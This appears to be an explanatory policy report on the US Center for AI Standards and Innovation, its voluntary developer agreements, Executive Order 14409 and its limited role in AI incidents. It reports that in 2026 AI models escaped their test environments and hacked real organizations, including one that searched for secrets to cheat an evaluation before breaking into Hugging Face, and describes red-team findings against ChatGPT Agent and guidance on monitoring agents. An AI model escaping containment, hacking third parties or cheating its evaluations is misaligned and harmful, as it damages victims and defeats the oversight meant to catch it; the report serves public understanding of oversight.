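# What the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can and cannot do in an AI incident

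## How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and what its job is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests the most capable AI models and writes guidance on how to test and secure them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under every name, it has relied on companies agreeing to show it their models and has had no power to compel them.

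That dependence became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and hacked real organizations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. What CAISI could do in the days after such an event depends first on its job.

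### Frontier models, standards bodies and regulators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are, because the technology has improved. Government testers care that these models are general-purpose because a model trained to do many things, including repairing software, also tends to be good at finding security flaws in it, and testing is needed to find out how good. Some frontier models are internal models, which a developer runs inside the company and has not released. Outsiders can't test these without the developer's help.

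NIST is a natural home for this work because it specializes in measurement. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works with NIST on AI, describes the agency's field as measurement science, standards and technology. NIST also keeps official time and sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments. Companies follow its standards because they find them useful, or because a customer or another agency requires them to.

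A regulator has enforcement power, the legal authority to demand information, inspect, order a halt or impose a penalty without the company's consent. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground an aircraft over the manufacturer's objection. CAISI cannot order a company to withdraw a model, and the administration never intended it to have that power. At an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people want a place to find out whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

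### From Safety Institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023, according to Counsel Stack's notes to the US Code. The AI Safety Institute started inside NIST that year and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that the aim was to reduce the risks of AI models. She emphasized watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. The institute was also talking to allied governments about a level playing field for companies, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

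Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put all this in doubt, and the institute was absent from that year's AI summit in Paris. By late May the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. Five days after that report, the administration announced that the new name would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "Safety".

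Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards." Carvao (2025) reasonably called this language somewhat contradictory in an opinion piece the next day.

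In the statement, Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and gave it six functions. CAISI would also work with other parts of Commerce, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. A week later, NIST's acting director confirmed to the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

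### The six functions

**Guidelines and voluntary standards.** CAISI develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. For example, it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST et al., 2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, meaning models with tools that let them act on their own. Some of the advice is ordinary security practice, such as limiting an agent's network access to an approved list, and some is specific to AI. Johnson highlighted a warning against relying solely on other AI systems to watch a model under test. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, had told Congress that same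 month that frontier companies were doing almost exactly that, because their test runs produce more data than people can read.

In November 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and NIST is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person at some task, such as making a weapon. A company can ignore both the finished guidance and the ten practices without breaking any CAISI rule.

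CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and outside evaluators, and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Most of its access to unreleased models comes from these agreements. Lutnick told it to focus this work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

He did not define "demonstrable". It most naturally means a risk that an evaluator can show in an experiment, for example by giving a model some flawed software to see whether it breaks in, or by comparing how far people get with a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test would then get the lowest priority. So would harms with no clear link to national security, which probably include the fake content that Kelly wanted to watermark. The words "such as" leave the list open, but it doesn't name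 models that act against their operators' wishes. If a model does so by hacking, though, "cybersecurity" covers the skill it used.

**Assessments of US and foreign systems.** CAISI compares the capabilities of American AI systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and reports on the state of international competition. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them. It therefore has freer access to these Chinese models than to an American company's internal models, which it can see only by invitation.

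**Security flaws and foreign influence.** CAISI looks for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. This function covers only adversaries' systems, although Lutnick spoke in his introduction of vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad."

CAISI works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations and assessments. It also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when the government buys it.

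CAISI represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and works for American dominance of international AI standards. This work is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement. CAISI has also continued technical work with foreign partners, including a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How much the renaming changed

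Carvao saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Nextgov likewise interpreted the change as support for the administration's preferred light-touch regulation, and noted that the duty to argue against foreign rules was new. People who had wanted a safety institute had some reason to see the change as a retreat, if only because the new name dropped the word "safety".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, viewed the change more favorably. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited support from both parties and from industry, and said lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority".

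On incidents, Carson's reading fits the facts better. The guidance, agreements and evaluations all carried over. The old institute had no enforcement power for Lutnick to take away, and neither version had the authority that Carson asked for. The range of harms the office covers and its posture abroad did change.

### What is not on the list

None of CAISI's six listed functions is to receive reports of incidents, investigate them or respond to an emergency, and the list doesn't contain the word "incident".

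If an American company's model broke into someone else's network, CAISI could test the model as part of its evaluation work, provided the company agreed. It could also confer with the Department of Homeland Security, though the stated purpose of that coordination is evaluation and assessment, not incident response. Its work on backdoors and covert behavior would not apply, because the model isn't an adversary's. The company might well call CAISI, its usual contact in government, but Lutnick made CAISI the contact for testing and research, and nothing in the six functions requires a company to report anything to it.

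The White House gave CAISI a part in incident response in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, reproduces the relevant passage on a slide. The passage calls on the government to build AI into its existing incident response plans. NIST, "including CAISI", is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks take AI into account, which means that CAISI helps write plans that others will carry out.

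NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, distinguishes two activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. CAISI is well placed for information sharing, but its six functions do not make it the body designated to receive incident reports.

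More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published the findings in November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). That was six months after the workshop and four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. The future work NIST identified includes updating its standard guide on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what among the companies that develop AI models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them.

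The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more concrete. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, that counts as an instruction and falls outside the definition. Harm to a third party isn't necessary, so an escape that the company catches internally still qualifies. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government".

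### The 2026 change of name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It tells the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. Until Congress acts, "SI agent" in a federal document means an AI agent.

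Agencies quickly adopted the new term. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, and the NSA's center for AI security took up the term too. The exact date of CAISI's own change is harder to establish. The joint guidance of October 16 appears to be the first dated document to use the new name, which would put the change within the seventeen days after the order.

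In the same weeks, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, whose mandate includes the government's dealings with AI companies. According to Open Magazine, its four leaders come from the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none comes from Commerce. NIST still describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing and research, and it is unclear how the two roles fit together.

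The office's six functions barely changed. Its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists them in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other edit to the list replaces the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that Lutnick had named as CAISI's partner on standards, with "NIST staff" in both places it appeared. The focus on demonstrable risks and the clause about burdensome foreign regulation remain word for word. The Action Plan and a summer of break-ins by AI models came between the two versions, but NIST added no function for dealing with incidents.

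## What the developer agreements give the government

CAISI depends on companies' consent, which it arranges ahead of time through developer agreements. In these agreements, an AI company volunteers access to its models for testing and research. NIST has announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its announcements describe a fairly generous arrangement for routine testing but don't cover what a company must do for CAISI after an incident.

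### Who has signed

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 29, 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

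At the time, NIST said the evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order on AI and on promises the companies had made to his administration. Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the agreements remained in effect.

CAISI renegotiated the agreements sometime before May 2026. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, says the aim was to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but doesn't give the date or the clauses that changed. The emphasis in NIST's descriptions of the agreements shifted from safety risks and ways to mitigate them in 2024 to national security and the state of international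 competition in 2026, and the 2026 description didn't mention the British institute.

The same announcement, dated May 5, 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The timing was probably influenced by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company had restricted the month before. The trade publication CIO Dive noted that national security officials were pressing the administration for more oversight because of models like Mythos.

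In late June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the government review its most capable models. The New York Times reported that month that the administration had been emailing Meta to press for a review, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, cited the same report and wrote that the government wanted Meta to sign an evaluation agreement, and that the other five companies had already submitted their latest models to CAISI. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, Hale reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026).

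No news outlet appears to have reported a signature since. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped shape the White House Accord, the voluntary safety document of September 2026, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). But the accord is separate from an agreement with CAISI.

CAISI also has partners that aren't frontier developers. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to the AI industry, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in partnership with CAISI. The benchmark should help agencies judge the risk of using a model for chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a partnership can give CAISI better tests, but it doesn't give it access to a frontier company's unreleased models.

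### What the companies share

Most public information about the current terms comes from NIST's May 2026 announcement. CAISI can evaluate a model before release and continue assessing it afterward. Testing before release lets the company fix the model or hold it back. Testing afterward catches problems that depend on the finished product's accounts, tools and connections to other software, which may not exist in final form before release.

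Developers also "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which are probably the most valuable thing they share. A released model will usually refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, but an evaluator can learn very little from the refusal about whether the model is able to help. With the safeguards off, the evaluator can measure what the model is capable of. Separate tests of the ordinary version then show how well the safeguards hide that ability. An outsider with a paid account can attempt only this second kind of test. "Frequently" implies that companies sometimes don't provide these versions, and NIST didn't say who decides.

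Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST's own expertise is in measurement, so a specialist in the field is better placed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a chemical weapon.

The agreements support testing in classified settings too. Some of the best test questions are secret, because a list of the hard steps in making a weapon would help someone make one. In a classified setting, experts can put those questions to a model without revealing them to the company or the public. But people without a clearance, probably including most of the engineers who built the model, may never learn exactly what it got right.

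By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. If all of them took place under the agreements, that is about two a month since August 2024, a respectable pace for a small office. It also suggests that the companies were handing over models. The total is otherwise hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models, separate tests done before release from those done after, or report how often a company changed something as a result.

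NIST also said it had drafted the agreements with the flexibility to respond rapidly as AI advances. If a company wanted CAISI's help the day after an incident, the two might be able to start without new paperwork. But the same flexibility would presumably let a company that didn't want help take its time.

### Who sees the results

The developer sees at least some of the test results, since one purpose of the agreements is to drive "voluntary product improvements". Because these improvements are voluntary, a company can read a worrying result and release the model anyway. The agencies that take part in the testing also see results, and another stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear picture of what AI can do.

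The White House has become more involved in running CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Both details come from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information that cited unnamed officials. Two former officials gave a consistent account in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), saying CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

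Critics told ABC News they feared this could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true in an incident, since a White House official can reach a chief executive faster than a NIST evaluator can, but might also mute an inconvenient finding.

The public sees very little of this testing, and anyone outside the government and the companies currently has to take the results of those 40 evaluations on faith. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News compared this with car safety, where the government runs the crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Even in 2024, the agreements with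 OpenAI and Anthropic provided no public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

### The legal form, and the missing terms

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, one for each company. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and it rarely lets either sue if the other stops. A company that withheld its next model would probably not be breaking any law.

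NIST did not specify the form of the 2026 agreements or say whether renegotiation changed the form of the earlier ones. Federal laboratories can use a more formal cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that can settle who owns the results and what stays confidential. If CAISI now uses such contracts, its partners may have firmer duties than they had in 2024, though each company would still have chosen to accept them.

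Four subjects are missing from the public announcements, and each of them would matter in the first days after a model caused harm:

- Incidents. Nothing public obliges a company to tell CAISI that its model has hurt someone, or to let CAISI examine the model afterward. The nearest thing is a general reference to information-sharing.
- Internal models. In both announcements, NIST defined access by reference to public release. CAISI has tested models that were unreleased at the time, but the companies may have been about to release them. A model that a company means to keep for its own use has no release date, so it's unclear when, if ever, CAISI would get to see it.
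- Notice. NIST did not say how long before a release CAISI gets the model, or whether a company must warn CAISI before it cuts off access. Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate voluntary channel in June 2026, at least gives a figure for its own review: up to 30 days.
- Termination. NIST did not say who can end an agreement or how quickly. It also didn't say what happens afterward to any models and data that CAISI still holds.

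The signed texts may deal with all four. Confidentiality would be normal in an arrangement that covers trade secrets and weapons research, and the administration has also kept related documents private. It finalized its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and still hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). But a victim of an AI break-in, or a member of Congress, can't plan around a clause without knowing whether it exists.

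Each new agreement improves the testing of models before public release, but a model can do damage long before then. The July 2026 intrusion grew out of one of OpenAI's own evaluations, in which the model searched for secret information that would help it cheat, according to OpenAI.

### When the arrangement worked: ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented success dates from July 2025 and concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI described it that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, mostly for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The two then agreed for the first time to a search for security flaws in the product itself.

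OpenAI gave CAISI early access to its agent so the team could learn how the system worked. After the release, the team attacked the agent and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

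At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But after further work, the team built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is about as well as such an arrangement can go. CAISI had people who understood both ordinary software security and AI, and they kept working on a problem that a quicker review would have dismissed. They also knew whom to tell, which someone outside the arrangement might have spent that business day trying to find out.

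This case is a limited guide to how an incident would go, for two reasons. The product was already public when CAISI attacked it, so early access helped the team understand the system but didn't keep the flaws from reaching users. OpenAI and CAISI also had almost the same interests. OpenAI wanted to close a hole before criminals found it, nobody had reported any harm, and the company came out looking responsible. After a real break-in, the company may face lawsuits, and a government evaluator's findings could be used as evidence against it.

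### Is consent better than compulsion?

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that it gives the government earlier and broader access than a legal demand would. The evidence for broader access is good, and the best of it comes from Britain, whose AI Security Institute also works with OpenAI by agreement. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so the testers could continue, and built new test setups in response to what they found. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August, and the British team filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

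A regulator could get a company's documents with a subpoena, and could get the model with the right statute. It would have a harder time getting an engineer to rebuild a test setup when the previous week's results suggest a better one, because that cooperation depends on the company wanting the tests to succeed.

The evidence for "earlier" is weaker. CAISI does see models before release, but a law could also require that. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaborations go deeper than one-off tests before a release. This is plausible, but it supports continuous access whether voluntary or mandatory. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because a company will readily write a blog post about a flaw it fixed in a day but not about a CAISI request it turned down.

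The main objection to these agreements is that a company can withhold access when it has most to hide. The company usually knows about trouble before the government does. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the July 2026 activity, while Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped it on their own systems. CAISI had no comparable view of either network. A company with no duty to report can then choose when to call CAISI, which version of the model to share, and whether to have its lawyers review everything first.

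There is no public case of a company with an agreement denying CAISI access after an incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because requests and refusals are as private as the terms of the agreements, and a refusal could easily go unnoticed.

Meta's case shows that a major developer can stay outside the arrangement for nearly two years and keep releasing models. On July 9, 2026, about two weeks after saying that it hoped to sign an agreement, Meta published its evaluation report for a new model, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta (2026) had found that the model reached its "high risk" threshold in some areas before protections, judged that the protections reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model under its own framework. Meta was also on Johnson's list of companies whose models escaped their test environments that summer. This doesn't show that Meta was hiding anything,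 and negotiations over access to a company's most valuable property can be slow for ordinary reasons. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about Executive Order 14409, warning of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Consent isn't entirely free. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name", and a company that gets emails from the administration asking it to sign may well agree. Companies also face commercial pressure. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that for corporate technology buyers the new agreements were a form of "political insurance", because a supplier out of favor with Commerce could be a liability to any business that wants federal contracts. But working with CAISI doesn't protect a company from all government action. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even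 though the company had been working with CAISI since 2024.

Months of pressure like this can get a company to sign an agreement. The pressure has much less influence on what the company hands over when its model has just broken into someone's servers and its lawyers are advising it to say nothing. Voluntary testing is productive because companies cooperate, and an incident puts that cooperation at risk. The case for relying on consent is therefore strong for routine testing, where a government that replaced the current agreements with subpoenas would probably learn less, but weak for the days after an incident.

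CAISI relies on developers' cooperation alone, but the government can have both cooperation and legal powers. Bank examiners have legal powers and still get a great deal of everyday cooperation from banks, partly because both sides know the powers exist.

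## The June 2026 order on testing before release

While CAISI was recruiting more companies in the spring of 2026, the White House was preparing a second voluntary channel for testing models before release. President Trump created it on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order covers only models with advanced hacking ability and gives the key decision to the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency. It doesn't mention CAISI.

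### Why the order came when it did

The order was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted in April. Through its Glasswing program, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could fix flaws in their software. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, from thezvi's newsletter, quotes a post by the program's head, Logan Graham, saying that tests by the security company XBOW and the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed a "step change". It also calls OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a big jump, though well short of Mythos. Officials therefore had reason to expect more such models soon.

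Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

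The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies one other notable change to this part of the draft: the lead agencies must also consult the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary is to act through the director of NIST, which is the signed order's only connection to CAISI.

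### From benchmark to trusted partners

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system. They were to start by creating a classified benchmark to test models' cyber capabilities and setting a threshold score. A model that scores past the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Keeping the test tasks secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means the company can't check for itself whether its model qualifies. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

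The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. A developer can ask for a decision while still developing its model. The order does not require the NSA to wait for a request, but the NSA would need the developer's help to test a model that nobody outside the company can use. Designating a model places no duty on its developer.

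A developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organizations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get the model before the public does. The government could therefore see a model considerably more than 30 days before its public release, so Breaking Defense (2026) isn't quite right to describe this as 30 days before publication. The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order.

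Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. As with Glasswing, the aim is to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers have an equally capable tool.

Nothing in this section of Trump's order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can skip every step, and the order contains no penalty for doing so.

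### CAISI's place in the new system

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which defends civilian government networks, lead the work on testing. Austin and Barsky (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, saw the order as raising the NSA and the Treasury to "central oversight roles". The Treasury also runs a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which it must set up with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.

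The lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, on both the benchmark and the voluntary framework. But the order doesn't list Commerce or NIST among those the NSA director consults about a particular model. CAISI's experts could therefore help design the benchmark but have no say in which models it covers.

The order demotes CAISI on cyber risks. A year earlier, Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. A company with a model that is very good at hacking now has a separate route to the government, run by agencies with far larger budgets than CAISI and closer ties to the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight, objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

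CAISI still has much to do. The order does not change the developer agreements, and its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and CAISI would remain the natural place to test it.

CAISI's staff may also do some of the cyber testing in practice. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order didn't settle which organizations should carry out technical work such as building the benchmark. The order also relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. An agency short of money and evaluators might well borrow CAISI's staff. But on June 5, Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum directing several agencies, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to work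 with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. That could include joint testing, which overlaps with CAISI's work.

### The unpublished framework

The administration met its deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Officials discussed it with a handful of leading AI companies on August 4.

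Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages of records in mid-September, but almost all of the text was redacted (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

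The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. The second question matters to CAISI because of its work with the British institute. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in the summer that restricting foreign safety institutes' access weakens the evidence and trust that governments need in a shared crisis.

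On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December, there is no sign that the administration has published the framework.

The best description of the withheld records is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a little-known site's summary of the government's letter and index. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government argues that releasing records like this one could cause "grave damage to national security", and also that they are protected as presidential communications and internal deliberation. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*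 reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft, which makes the second claim a little awkward.

Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was final. The index partly shows how the joint choice works, since it says the names came from confidential customer lists that had gone to the National Cyber Director's office.

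The other known details come from unnamed sources and people who attended briefings. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Several officials, rather than one agency, would run the review.

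Open-weight models are exempt from the new framework, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, so CAISI's own evaluations are more useful for those models than the framework is.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in his Lawfare article. He made the case at length in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does.

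On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use, had been public for three days, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). Commerce used its export control powers and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and the company disabled access, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

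On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI also said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that seems right.

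Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime". The White House disagrees. Spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

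Events support Conner's argument more than the text of the order does. A licensing system needs a penalty for acting without a license, and the order has none. Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of Trump's promise not to require licenses, but that promise covers only what Section 3 authorizes. Commerce acted under a different power, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The directive to Anthropic went against the spirit of the order but did not breach it.

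According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a formal licensing requirement because the administration would need a statute to create one and the order doesn't invoke any, but informal pressure is harder to challenge.

A company that agrees to a White House request never gets a ruling on whether the White House could have required it to comply. The export control directive rested on existing powers, so the lack of a licensing statute didn't protect Anthropic.

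Conner also writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The Fable 5 case doesn't establish this. The framework didn't exist at the time, so Anthropic could not have refused to take part in it, and Commerce was reacting to reports that users could get around the model's safeguards. Clearer evidence would be a case where a company declined the review, released a covered model anyway and was then punished for it, but no such case is public.

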